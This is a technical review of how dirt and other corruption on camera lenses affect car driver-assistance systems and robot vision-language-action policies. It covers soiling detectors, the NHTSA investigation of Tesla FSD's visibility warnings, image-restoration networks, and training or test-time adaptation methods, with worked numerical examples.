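Carmakers' suppliers moved on to trained networks, which can combine many such signs. *SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019), from the supplier Valeo, used the four cameras that give a car an all-round view. It defined soiling as opaque if nobody could say what was behind it, and as transparent if the scene was blurred or distorted but its colours were still recognisable. Water in the recordings was often opaque by this definition.

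People outlined the soiling in 76,448 images, and the network learned to label tiles of 64 × 64 pixels. It shared its first layers with a network that the car already used to find objects, which saved computation. On the front camera it found 99% of the soiled tiles, but only 59% of the tiles it flagged were soiled. The right-hand camera had the highest share of correct flags, at 71%. In a separate comparison of training methods for labelling whole images, the true positive rate was only 52% to 58%, so the 99% isn't a general measure of how much dirt the network could find.

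Motion-blurred areas often came out as transparent soiling. This is awkward for a robot, whose wrist camera blurs whenever the arm moves quickly.

*TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) estimates the share of each image tile's area that is clean or covered by transparent, semi-transparent or opaque soiling. Earlier versions gave each tile only the label with the highest score. In one example from the paper, a tile that scores 47% for clean, 5% for transparent, 13% for semi-transparent and 35% for opaque would be labelled "clean", although the three kinds of soiling add up to 53%. The new network's typical error was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it ran about ten times as fast as a network that outlines the dirt pixel by pixel.

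They also tested the older kind of label on a grid of 4 × 4 tiles. The network labelled 91% of clean tiles and 89% of opaque ones correctly, but only 70% of semi-transparent tiles and 58% of transparent ones. When it mislabelled a soiled tile, it usually chose another kind of soiling, and it labelled less than 1% of soiled tiles as clean.

False alarms are the larger problem. The network flagged 9% of clean tiles as soiled, and a third of the tiles in the test were soiled, far more than on most working cameras. If only 1% of tiles were soiled, the network would correctly flag about 99 out of 10,000 tiles and wrongly flag about 890, so nine alarms in ten would be false. Clouds and sun glare caused some of the false alarms in the test. A cloud moves through the image as the car turns, so requiring an alarm to persist in the same tile for many frames would remove some of these errors.

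The results may also be too favourable. Both datasets consist of video frames taken at short intervals, so nearly identical images can appear in both the training and test sets if the data is split by frame rather than by recording. Das and colleagues found that randomly altering the training images lowered the score on their validation images. They suspect that their scenes varied too little, which lets a network score well by memorising them.

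### What an alarm can trigger

In a car, the most direct response to a dirty lens is to wash it. The system that Uřičář and colleagues describe sprays warm water, which also melts ice, and some systems then blow the lens dry. The water comes from a tank that someone has to refill, so false alarms waste water. Few robot arms have such a system, but an alarm can prompt a person to wipe the lens.

Software can also ignore the dirty part of the image. This is easy for a program that lists the objects it finds, because it can lower its confidence in any object near the dirt. A policy that maps pixels directly to movement has no such list. Painting the dirty region black doesn't help much either, because a policy trained on complete images hasn't been trained to handle black patches. Uřičář and colleagues noted in 2019 that convolutional networks combine information from the whole image, and that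 nobody had studied how they behave when part of it is soiled.

A robot arm above a table can usually stop safely, but not while it is pouring water. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres every second and can't simply stop in its lane. If a person is supposed to take over, the alarm has to come early enough for them to react.

### The US investigation of Tesla

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating late warnings in Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance software. In mid-2021 Tesla began phasing out radar and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded.

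NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD system in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The number of vehicles under investigation rose from 2.4 million to 3.2 million, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. NHTSA's summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In some, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

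Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of similar crashes.

The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency still called the defect "alleged" and asked whether Tesla intended to recall vehicles for each change it had made. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August.

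The letter mainly concerns glare, fog and airborne dust. It excludes conditions that the car can clear itself, such as ordinary rain on the windscreen, so a dirty lens is at most a side issue. But its questions would suit any detector of degraded images. NHTSA asks how long the software takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. It also asks how often each of two versions of the detector was right, gave a false alarm or missed a case.

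A detector with a lower threshold catches more bad images but also makes the car brake or warn more often for no reason. The agency therefore wants to know whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false alarms led to more missed cases. Even a correct detection is of little use if the driver doesn't notice the alert, and the agency also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

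### Undoing the dirt

Restoration tries to spare the robot from having to stop. If software knew exactly how the dirt affected each pixel, it could solve the equation by Gu and colleagues for the clean image:

I₀ = (I − g · b)/a.

Here I is the recorded brightness, I₀ is the clean brightness, a is the fraction of light that gets past the dirt, and g · b is the stray light. Dividing by a also magnifies errors. Suppose the sensor noise is 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. At a = 0.8 it grows to 0.0125, which is harmless. At a = 0.1 it grows to 0.1, half the brightness difference between the cup's rim and the table in the earlier example. At a = 0 the equation can't be solved for I₀.

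In practice, a and b are unknown for a fresh splash. Current methods train a network on pairs of dirty and clean images to reverse the dirt's effect on the image and fill in what is missing.

### The Corruption Restoration Transformer

Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues built such a network for VLAs, the Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT). It repairs each camera image before passing it to the policy, which stays unchanged.

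To obtain clean images, they ran the policies in simulation without corruption and kept one successful run for each of the 10 LIBERO-10 tasks and 50 Meta-World tasks. They then applied the same five corruptions they had used to test the policies, which gave 27,310 pairs of clean and corrupted images for LIBERO-10 and 21,350 for Meta-World. They trained a separate CRT for each benchmark.

Training involves two networks. The generator G is a transformer that divides the corrupted image x′ into patches, compares them with one another and outputs a repaired image G(x′). The discriminator D receives either a repaired image or a clean one and estimates the probability that it is clean. The discriminator trains to tell them apart, while the generator trains to make that harder. The generator minimises

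L = 10 · L₁ + 1 · (1 − SSIM) + 0.05 · L_adv.

L₁ is the absolute difference between the repaired image and the clean original x. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares their local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 if the images are identical. L_adv, the adversarial loss, is high when the discriminator classifies the image as a repair. The other two terms tend to produce blurred results, and grasping requires sharp outlines, so the loss includes L_adv.

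Suppose a repaired image has an average error of 0.02 per pixel and an SSIM of 0.95, and the discriminator assigns it a 50% probability of being real. With the usual logarithmic form of the adversarial loss, the pixel-error, SSIM and adversarial terms contribute 0.20, 0.05 and 0.035 to the total loss. The small weight on the adversarial term keeps the generator's output close to the original image.

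None of the three terms in the training loss depends on the robot's actions. A 20 × 20 pixel cup fills only 0.3% of a 360 × 360 pixel LIBERO image. If the generator replaced the cup with bare table, and the two differed in brightness by 0.3, the first term would rise by less than 0.01. An error that ruins the episode can therefore add very little to the loss.

### Gains and losses with the CRT

The table shows success rates with the CRT in place, followed by the change from the same policy without it, in percentage points.

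| Corruption | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | SmolVLA, LIBERO-10 | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% (−1) | 33% (−10) | 47% (−11) |
| Water drops | 87% (+19) | 15% (+4) | 43.3% (+3.3) |
| Central black square | 89% (+24) | 11% (−5) | 40.6% (+7.6) |
| Sensor noise | 79% (−8) | 4% (−9) | 34.6% (+7.0) |
| Black lines, 20% | 89% (+27) | 15% (+14) | 41.4% (+21.4) |
| Black lines, 50% | 87% (+85) | 3% (+3) | 32.2% (+11.6) |

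For π0.5, the CRT nearly removed the effects of water drops, the black square and both sets of lines. With water drops, it raised success from 68% to 87%. With sensor noise, however, the CRT lowered success from 87% to 79%, although the paper includes this result among the recoveries.

SmolVLA gained much less, and repairing images that were already clean lowered its success rate from 43% to 33% on LIBERO-10 and from 58% to 47% on Meta-World. If each LIBERO-10 result comes from 100 episodes, chance could explain the 10-point drop. The Meta-World results are mostly multiples of 0.2%, which would fit 500 episodes each, and with that many episodes chance is very unlikely to explain the 11-point drop. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues think small VLAs tolerate the slight changes in a repaired image less well than large VLAs do.

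None of the reported tests held out a type of corruption or a task from training. In the tests, the drops and lines fell in new random places, but the CRT had trained on all five corruptions and on frames from every task. The results therefore show what restoration can achieve when engineers know the fault and the workplace in advance, but not how the CRT would handle a fingerprint, or a kitchen it had never seen.

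Whether to leave a restorer on all the time depends on how often the lens is dirty. Let q be the share of episodes with a dirty lens, G the gain in those episodes and L the loss in clean ones. Restoration pays off if q · G > (1 − q) · L, or

q > L/(G + L).

Restoring the image raises π0.5's success rate by 19 points when there are water drops on the lens and lowers it by 1 point when the lens is clean, so restoration is worthwhile if the lens is wet in more than 5% of episodes. For SmolVLA on Meta-World, the gain is 3.3 points and the loss is 11, so the lens would have to be wet in more than 77% of episodes.

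Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the CRT only when software detects a corruption. If a detector caught 99% of wet lenses and wrongly flagged 9% of clean ones, roughly the car network's results for tiles, the threshold for SmolVLA would fall from 77% to 23%. A detector with fewer false alarms would lower it further.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The CRT takes 10 to 50 milliseconds per image, while the policies themselves take hundreds.

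### FlowDec: using the previous image and the last movement

For navigation, Zhang and Chen trained FlowDec without the corruptions used in their tests. They altered clean images with general-purpose augmentations, including one that mixes in other pictures, and trained the network to recover the originals. Their results are therefore better evidence than the CRT results of how well restoration handles unfamiliar faults.

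FlowDec works on a compressed version of the image, a list of numbers z from which a decoder can rebuild the picture. Its method, flow matching, starts from random noise z₀ and moves step by step towards the clean image z₁. Points on the way are mixtures,

zₜ = t · z₁ + (1 − t) · z₀,

with t rising from 0 to 1. The direction of travel is always z₁ − z₀. In training both ends are known, so the network learns to predict this direction from zₜ, t and the corrupted image. In use it receives only the corrupted image and follows its own predictions. Zhang and Chen found that starting from 95% noise and 5% corrupted image worked better than starting from pure noise, because the result stayed closer to the real scene.

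The network can also use the previous frame. It then receives the robot's last movement and the difference between that frame's corrupted and repaired versions, which estimates what the corruption looks like. This should work well for dirt that stays in place. But an error in one repaired frame can spread to the next, so FlowDec normally repairs each frame separately and uses the previous one only if the result looks inconsistent.

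To judge consistency, Zhang and Chen measured how the compressed image usually changes when the robot moves forward, turns left or turns right, using 2.4 million pairs of frames. FlowDec compares each new repair with the typical change for the last movement and calculates a distance w. If w exceeds 0.25, it makes a second repair using the previous frame. If the second repair has a smaller distance w̃, the output is

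w̃/(w̃ + w) · (first repair) + w/(w̃ + w) · (second repair).

With distances of 0.4 and 0.2, for example, the output is one third of the first repair and two thirds of the second.

FlowDec raised the success rate of the navigation agent NaVid by a relative 25% on Room-to-Room and 9% on Room-Across-Room, averaged over snow, fog, image compression, low contrast and two kinds of noise. On Room-to-Room, success rose from about 22% to 27%, compared with 41% on clean images, so FlowDec recovered a little over a quarter of the loss. On Room-Across-Room, it recovered about a fifth. On clean images, it lowered success by at most half a percentage point.

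Three other restorers often did worse than no restoration. On Room-to-Room with compressed images, NaVid succeeded in 28.0% of episodes without restoration but in only 18.8% to 22.7% with these restorers. Two of them produced frames that looked convincing individually, but the same wall could look different from one frame to the next. NaVid infers its location from a series of images, and Zhang and Chen argue that consistency between frames matters more for it than the quality of each frame.

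FlowDec adds 173 milliseconds to the 370 that NaVid needs per step, or about 12 seconds over a typical episode of 70 steps. On a four-legged robot, it raised total successes from 14 to 25 out of 80. The indoor trials had added noise, the outdoor trials had strong light changes and motion blur, and none had dirt on the lens. Of the six simulated corruptions, fog and low contrast come closest to a greasy film, and none resembles a splash of mud.

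### Restoring photographs of real dirt

Park and colleagues tested four restoration networks on their photographs of real mud, water and condensation. They measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for brightness values between 0 and 1 is

PSNR = −20 · log₁₀(e),

where e is the root-mean-square error of the repaired image. The best network, DiffUIR, reached 31.8 decibels for water, 27.1 for condensation and 24.9 for mud, with the dirty plate directly against the lens. These values correspond to errors of 0.026, 0.044 and 0.057. Visible traces remained wherever the dirt was thick.

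A better-looking image did not reliably help a second network recognise objects. The table shows semantic segmentation results with and without restoration, averaged over clean and dirty glass. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels labelled correctly.

| Segmentation network | Restoration | mIoU | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | None | 45.4 | 78.6% |
| DINOv2 | DiffUIR | 45.4 | 74.2% |
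| DINOv2 | NAFNet | 43.6 | 74.2% |
| Mask2Former | None | 33.4 | 66.8% |
| Mask2Former | DiffUIR | 33.6 | 68.3% |
| Mask2Former | NAFNet | 33.5 | 66.9% |

Restoration lowered DINOv2's pixel accuracy by 4.4 points and raised Mask2Former's by 1.5 points at most. Park and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's large-scale pretraining explains the difference. Both networks had been trained on dirty images, so repaired images may have resembled their training data less than muddy ones did. The averages could also combine a gain for one contaminant with a loss for another.

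Park and colleagues trained two restorers on SIDL, a 2025 collection of smartphone pictures taken through dirty lenses, and tested them on images from their own dataset. For mud, NAFNet reached only 17.7 decibels, compared with 24.6 when trained on their dataset, so its squared error was nearly five times as large. Both collections contain real dirt, so a restorer trained only on simulated drops could have even more trouble with a real splash.

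### Objects that the restorer invents

A restoration model can only estimate what is behind an opaque spot, using the visible surroundings and what it learned in training. Two scenes that differ only behind the spot produce the same input, so the model repairs them the same way.

Suppose a black patch hides part of a table, and a cup stood there in 70% of the training images with the same surroundings. If d is the difference in brightness between cup and table, painting the cup gives an average L₁ error of 0.3 · d, and painting the table gives 0.7 · d. Any mixture of the two falls in between, so painting the cup every time minimises this loss. The adversarial term also penalises a faint cup more than a complete, sharp one. In the 30% of cases where the table is empty, the policy receives a clear picture of a cup that isn't there and may reach for it.

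π0.5's result with the central black square has to be read in this light. The CRT raised success to 89%, the same as for repaired clean images, although the square let no light through. The CRT had trained on frames from the same ten tasks, so it could learn what usually stands in the middle of each scene. If the objects start in nearly the same places in every episode, a good guess is enough. In a real kitchen, where someone may have moved the cup, the same guess could send the gripper to the wrong place.

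FlowDec's consistency check might not detect an invented object. It tests whether the image changes as it should when the robot moves, so an invented chair that shifts correctly from frame to frame would pass.

Software can recover a hidden object if another image shows it. Restoration software with enough memory could copy the cup from an earlier wrist-camera image in which the smudge didn't cover it. With a stationary scene camera, this works only if the lens got dirty after the episode began and the object hasn't moved since. Otherwise the information has to come from a second camera or from touch.

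A restoration model could also output a map of the regions it has filled in. The robot could treat those regions as unknown and check them with its wrist camera before reaching there. Researchers could measure how often policies act on filled-in content by covering the target's usual place with an opaque patch, removing the target in half the episodes, and counting how often the arm reaches for it anyway.

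## Training, redesigning or adapting the policy to tolerate a dirty lens

Engineers can change the policy to work with dirty images instead of repairing the images with restoration software. They can do this before the robot starts work, by training the policy on corrupted images or by building a network that filters them. Software can also adjust the policy's weights during an episode.

### Adding dirt to the demonstrations

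For behaviour cloning, the simplest change is to corrupt the recorded images and keep the recorded actions. Training then minimises the total of

L(π(c(oₜ)), aₜ),

where c adds a corruption to the clean image oₜ, and aₜ is the demonstrator's action. In the one-dimensional reaching example, a smear shifted every reading of the cup's position by 1 cm. A policy that has trained on images with that smear can learn to cancel the shift.

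Training can't teach a policy to locate a cup that none of its inputs reveals. Suppose a smear hides the cup completely, and the cup stood 5 cm to the left in half of the demonstrations and 5 cm to the right in the other half. If the training loss is squared error, the policy minimizes it by reaching for the midpoint, where the cup never stood. A policy that generates its actions from random noise, as π0 does, can reach to one side, but it will be wrong about half the time.

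The choice of corruption also matters. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' navigation robot did worse under spatter when trained with random crops and colour changes than when trained without them.

### A new fault each frame or one fault per episode

Jiang and colleagues tested two training schedules on ETPNav, a navigation agent that builds a map as it follows written directions. One sampled a new corruption for every frame, while the other sampled one type of corruption per episode and applied it to every frame.

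The second schedule resembles dirt on a lens more closely, because the agent has to build its map without waiting for a clearer frame. However, the schedule fixes only the type of corruption, so the blobs of spatter can still move.

Averaged over eight image corruptions, the agent kept 89% of its clean success rate with per-frame training and 92% with per-episode training. Its clean success rate was about 65%, so the difference is about 2 percentage points. The table gives success rates for six of the image corruptions and one depth corruption.

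| Corruption in the test | New fault each frame | One fault per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 52% | 66% |
| Defocus | 51% | 60% |
| Spatter | 59% | 62% |
| Black disc in the centre | 59% | 60% |
| Flare | 62% | 60% |
| Frames that go black at random | 58% | 52% |
| Missing depth readings | 51% | 25% |

Most of the advantage comes from the two kinds of blur. The gains on spatter and the black disc, which most resemble dirt, were only 3 points and 1 point. If each figure came from 100 separate episodes, chance could easily produce differences of that size, and even the 2-point difference in the average. Per-frame training did better when frames went black at random, as one would expect for a fault that comes and goes.

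Jiang and colleagues suggest that corruption that changes from frame to frame destabilises the agent's choice of waypoints, while a constant fault lets it update its map consistently. If so, there should be a clear benefit for depth faults, because ETPNav chooses its waypoints from depth images. Retention rose from 0.67 to 0.72 over four depth corruptions, but success with missing depth readings, the corruption most like a patch of mud over a depth camera, fell by half.

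Teacher-student training had better results on depth. A second agent learned to match the choices and internal features of one already trained on corrupted images. The second agent kept 93% of its success rate under image corruptions and 85% under depth corruptions, and its success rate was 66% with either spatter or missing depth readings. This method could suit a robot whose colour and depth cameras look through the same dirty window.

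All of these tests used corruption types from the training set, so they don't show how the policies handle an unfamiliar fault. A better test of persistence would train two groups of policies on the same kind of spatter, one with drops that stay in place for the whole episode and the other with drops that move every frame. Both groups would then be tested with the same fixed splash on the lens.

### Mild blur, covered regions and unfamiliar faults

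Guo and colleagues developed RobustVLA, a training method for robot arms that concentrates on the most damaging corruptions. It keeps a running score of how much each corruption raises the policy's training loss, adds a bonus for those it has rarely used, and usually trains on a high-scoring one. It also trains the policy to tolerate small errors in its own actions.

The "motion blur" in these tests is a Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel. It spreads light about as widely as a disc 4 pixels across, slightly more than the wrist camera's blur close to a cup in the earlier example. π0's success rate was 96.0% with clean images and 93.7% with blur, and RobustVLA raised the blurred result to 95.5%. OpenVLA gained much more under blur, from 59.3% to 80.9%. With randomly chosen training corruptions, π0's success under blur fell to 88.7%, so adding corruptions without regard to their effect can make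 a policy worse.

None of the image corruptions in this study covers a region of the lens, but the study also tests persistent errors in the robot's actions, and a fixed smear can cause a roughly constant error of this kind. π0 succeeded in 63.5% of trials under random action shifts of up to 0.04 in either direction, but in only 23.0% under a constant shift of 0.03. RobustVLA raised these rates to 69.8% and 42.3%, which means its training recovered only about a quarter of the success rate lost to the constant shift.

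Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) included covered regions among the image corruptions in *STRONG-VLA*, and they name dirty lenses as one cause. They argue that clean and corrupted images conflict in training because a policy benefits from attending to fine detail in clean images but from ignoring it in corrupted ones. They therefore train in two stages. The first introduces increasingly severe corruptions of the instructions and then of the images, and the second returns to clean data.

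For covered regions, difficulty is the number of covered pixels divided by the number of pixels in the whole image, |O|/|Ω|. A patch that covers 10% of the image in an empty corner therefore counts as harder than one that covers 1% but hides the cup. A schedule based on this measure may treat some of the most harmful smears as easy cases and introduce them early.

Xie and colleagues report smaller gains for corruptions that the policy had never trained on. For π0, the gains were up to 16.49% on familiar corruptions and 5.58% on unfamiliar ones. For OpenVLA-OFT, the gains were close, at 14.48% and 13.81%. These averages include garbled instructions as well as bad images, so the gain for a covered lens could be quite different.

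### A projector that compares channels

Fu and colleagues changed the network instead of the training images. They replaced VLA-Adapter's projector, the component that passes visual features to the language model, and called the resulting policy StableVLA. They trained it with ordinary crops and colour changes but none of the corruptions used in testing.

The projector receives a table of numbers, X, with one row for each patch of the image and one column, or channel, for each visual feature. It splits the channels into groups and, for each group, calculates

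G = (X · W)ᵀ · X,

where training sets the weights W. Each entry of G measures how strongly two channels rise and fall together over the image, much like a covariance. If one channel responds to the rim of a cup and another to its handle, both are high in the same patches, and their entry is large. Random noise in a third channel has no such relation to the cup.

A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns each entry into a gate between 0 and 1:

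A = sigmoid(τ · G).

Training also sets τ, which controls how sharply the gates open and close. A small network transforms X into new values V, and the filtered output is Z = V · A, so each gate sets how much one channel of V contributes to one channel of Z.

The formula above gives a gate of 0.5 for an entry of zero, although Fu and colleagues say that uncorrelated noise gets a gate near zero. Their derivation also subtracts a learned threshold. With τ = 1 and a threshold of 4, an entry of zero would give a gate of 0.02 and an entry of 8 a gate of 0.98. Without a threshold, noise would get a gate near zero only if the weights W made its entries strongly negative.

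The filter can weaken fine detail, so an MLP like the one in VLA-Adapter runs beside it to preserve that detail:

output = MLP(X) + tanh(λ) · Z.

With λ = 0.3, the filtered part has a weight of 0.29.

The theory fits sensor noise better than dirt. Noise varies independently from patch to patch, but a smear covers neighbouring patches and can change many channels together in those patches. Those channels then have a large entry in G, and their gates may stay open.

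### What the new projector gained

The simulated results for spatter are nevertheless strong. The table compares VLA-Adapter with StableVLA at severity 5. LIBERO figures are success rates, and CALVIN figures are the average number of instructions completed out of five.

| Tasks | All corruptions | Spatter | Defocus | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 58.5% → 82.0% | 88.0% → 95.2% | 6.6% → 65.0% | 93.6% → 94.4% |
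| LIBERO-Object | 29.3% → 70.2% | 6.0% → 93.4% | 0% → 24.8% | 0.2% → 94.8% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 47.3% → 71.9% | 61.0% → 91.2% | 36.4% → 47.2% | 46.2% → 81.4% |
| LIBERO-Long | 26.2% → 45.3% | 36.2% → 87.2% | 0% → 10.6% | 12.6% → 57.0% |
| CALVIN | 1.44 → 1.51 | 3.23 → 3.74 | 0 → 0.34 | 1.34 → 0.88 |

On LIBERO-Long, StableVLA's success rate under severe spatter was within 7 percentage points of its 93.6% rate on clean images. Under severe Gaussian blur and motion blur, it fell to 2.8% and 1.0%, respectively. StableVLA's new projector can suppress misleading features, but it can't recreate an edge that blur has removed from every camera image.

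On CALVIN, the average hardly changed, and StableVLA did worse than VLA-Adapter under fog, frost, snow and added brightness. The fog result is concerning because a greasy lens produces a similar haze.

The new projector may not account for all of the LIBERO gains. Fu and colleagues trained StableVLA themselves but used published weights for VLA-Adapter on LIBERO. They also switched off the MLP path at random during training to make the policy rely on the filter, and chose different rates for different task groups. Better evidence for the projector's effect comes from a variant of StableVLA that replaced the gate's sigmoid with a softmax, which made the channels compete for weight. Its average success on corrupted LIBERO images was 62.8%, compared with 79.1% for the original, so the form of the gate matters.

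On the physical robot, StableVLA completed 24 of 40 trials with clean lenses, 20 with oil and 19 with the plastic cover. VLA-Adapter completed 23, 14 and 8 under the same conditions. StableVLA's advantage was 28 percentage points with the plastic cover (95% interval about 7 to 45). With oil it was 15 points (95% interval −6 to 35), so chance could explain it.

The larger π0.5 completed 33 trials with a clean lens, 25 with oil and 21 with plastic. StableVLA's success count fell less, but π0.5 still completed more trials with a dirty lens. This is a reason to prefer π0.5 for a greasy kitchen, unless its size rules it out.

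### Learning from the rest of the last plan

Both approaches described so far change the policy before anyone knows which fault will occur. SALT (Self-supervised Adaptation from Leftover Trajectories), a method from Lee and colleagues, changes it after the fault appears, using actions that the policy has planned but the robot has not yet carried out.

Suppose each action chunk has six actions, the robot executes three before predicting again, and a drop of water lands on the lens after step 3. The table gives invented sideways movements in millimetres.

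| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan from the clean image | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | | | |
| Plan from the wet image | | | | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan after SALT's update | | | | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The old plan and the new one both cover steps 4 to 6. SALT uses the old values, 7, 6 and 5, as the target for the wet image. It adjusts the policy towards them, then predicts the chunk again. The robot executes 6, 5 and 4, and the remaining 3, 2 and 1 become the target for the next prediction. Later targets also come from wet images, but the policy that predicts them has been corrected using the clean plan.

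The leftover plan is a good target because it is closer than the plan from the corrupted image to what the policy would have done with a clean lens. In 1,000 simulated cases, Lee and colleagues compared both plans with the policy's prediction from a clean image of the same situation. The median distance from this prediction was 0.643 for the leftover plan and 1.294 for the plan from the corrupted image. The leftover plan still differs from the clean-image prediction because the policy made it eight actions earlier, from an older view.

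### The update and the gate

SmolVLA and GR00T N1.7, the two policies in the tests, generate actions by flow matching, the technique that FlowDec uses for images. Let Y be the leftover actions and ε random noise of the same size. SALT mixes them,

X = (1 − τ) · Y + τ · ε,

with τ between 0 and 1, and measures the error of the network's predicted direction v:

loss = average of ‖v(X, τ, oₜ, sₜ, g) − (ε − Y)‖².

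Only the actions that appear in both plans count towards the loss. SALT then takes five small steps to reduce this loss. It leaves most of the network fixed and adjusts 2,560 scaling factors in SmolVLA, each of which can weaken a component of the attention layers by up to 14% or strengthen it by up to 16%. SALT keeps these changes from one prediction to the next and discards them at the end of the episode.

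A gate decides when the updates begin. At each prediction, it compares every visual feature vector F with the one from the prediction before:

d = 1 − cos(F_previous, F_current).

It expresses these changes relative to normal variation, averages them and starts the updates if the average exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from 20 clean runs, so the gate needs no examples of dirt. Once the gate opens, it stays open until the episode ends.

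The gate is fairly crude. With SmolVLA, it opened unnecessarily in 26.5% of clean episodes, and with GR00T it missed most cases of motion blur and fog. The false alarms did little harm, since SmolVLA succeeded in 71.5% of clean episodes without SALT and 70.5% with it. Under corruption, updating at every prediction gave about the same success rate as using the gate, so the gate mainly saves computing time.

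### Success with SALT

When blur or fog began partway through LIBERO-10 episodes, SALT raised SmolVLA's average success rate from 43.9% to 53.2% and GR00T's from 58.7% to 66.0%, recovering about a third of the success rate each model had lost. SmolVLA gained most under Gaussian blur, from 25.0% to 43.0%. GR00T gained most under glass blur, from 40.0% to 54.0%, and hardly at all under fog.

Control experiments support the idea behind the method. Success was no higher than the unadapted policy's when the target was the policy's own corrupted prediction, a plan from another episode, or a leftover plan shifted by four actions. With the clean-image prediction as the target, which a real robot wouldn't have, success was 56.9%, and SALT came within 4 percentage points of that.

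In a control whose result is harder to explain, Lee and colleagues skipped only the first update after the fault appeared, so no target came directly from a clean image. Success was still 48.9%, which preserved about half of the full gain. Part of the benefit may come from keeping successive plans consistent, whatever their source.

SALT doesn't help in every case. On LIBERO-Spatial with Gaussian blur, it lowered GR00T's success rate from 87.0% to 81.0%. It can also keep using an outdated plan. If someone moves a cup just after the lens gets wet, that plan still sends the robot to the cup's old position.

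On the real arm, SALT raised average task progress from 0.46 to 0.61 under simulated blur and fog, and from 0.51 to 0.62 when the operator switched off the lights or put mesh over the overhead camera. In the mesh trials, complete successes rose from 6 to 14 out of 60. Bidirectional Decoding, which doesn't change the weights but picks the candidate plan that best fits the previous one, succeeded in 12. The mesh trials therefore provide little evidence that changing the weights works better than choosing a consistent plan, although SALT clearly outperformed Bidirectional Decoding in SmolVLA's simulations, where it scored 53.2% against 46.0%.

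### A lens that is dirty from the first frame

SALT needs at least one plan from a clean image. When corruption was present from the first frame, success was 32.5% without SALT and 32.9% with it, even with updates at every prediction. Under fog, success fell from 39.0% to 35.0%. When corruption started a tenth of the way through the episode, SALT raised success from 33.5% to 50.0%.

Scratches, dried splashes and dust are usually on the lens before the episode starts, so SALT barely helps with them. It suits problems that begin during the task, such as a splash from a sink, a slipped cover or fogging. The gate can miss gradual fogging, but when SALT updated at every prediction, it raised success from 37.6% to 46.0% for corruption that built up over the first eight predictions.

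When a camera already has a fault, engineers can train the policy on images with that fault. *VLA-ZO* (2026) describes this kind of adaptation in simulation. The demonstrations keep their original actions, but their rendered images show the target fault, such as strong Gaussian blur on the external camera while the wrist camera stays clean.

A workshop could do something similar by photographing a test card through the scratched lens protector, estimating the defect it causes in the image, and adding that defect to the images in old demonstrations. It could also record new demonstrations through the same lens, as long as the operator watches the table directly rather than the camera image. Either would take far longer than wiping off dust, so it makes most sense for damage that cleaning can't remove, such as a scratch on a part that is slow to replace.

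### Costs and the value of a second camera

The more robust policies did only slightly worse on clean images in the tests that measured this. RobustVLA lowered π0's clean success rate by 0.5 points, StableVLA was 0.8 points below VLA-Adapter on LIBERO-Long, and SALT lowered SmolVLA's rate by 1 point. Differences this small could be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues give no clean success rates for their retrained navigation agents.

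The break-even rule for restoration applies here too. If SALT loses 1 point in clean episodes and gains 9.3 points in episodes where a fault appears midway, it helps overall once such faults affect about 10% of episodes. For StableVLA on LIBERO-Long, which gains 19.1 points at severity 5, the threshold is 4%.

The methods differ more clearly in computing time. RobustVLA adds computation only during training, and StableVLA's new projector adds fewer than 10 million parameters to a policy with half a billion. SALT performs its updates while the robot waits. On a data-centre graphics processor, a normal SmolVLA prediction took 135 milliseconds and one with an update took 559. If the robot executes 25 actions per prediction at 30 actions per second, the update would lengthen each cycle of predicting and moving from about 0.97 to 1.39 seconds. A smaller computer on the robot would probably take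 longer.

In simulation, a clean second camera helped about as much as SALT. The table gives SmolVLA's average success on LIBERO-10, with corruption starting partway through.

| | Both cameras corrupted | Wrist camera clean |
|---|---|---|
| Without SALT | 43.9% | 54.0% |
| With SALT | 53.2% | 60.4% |

The two benefits largely add up. A second camera can also give a new view of an object hidden behind the dirt, which none of these changes to the policy can do. It doesn't need the other lens to start clean, so it can help when that lens has a scratch or an old splash. But the clean camera has to show the right part of the scene. In the real mesh trials, the wrist camera was clear throughout, yet even with SALT the arm failed in 46 of 60 attempts.
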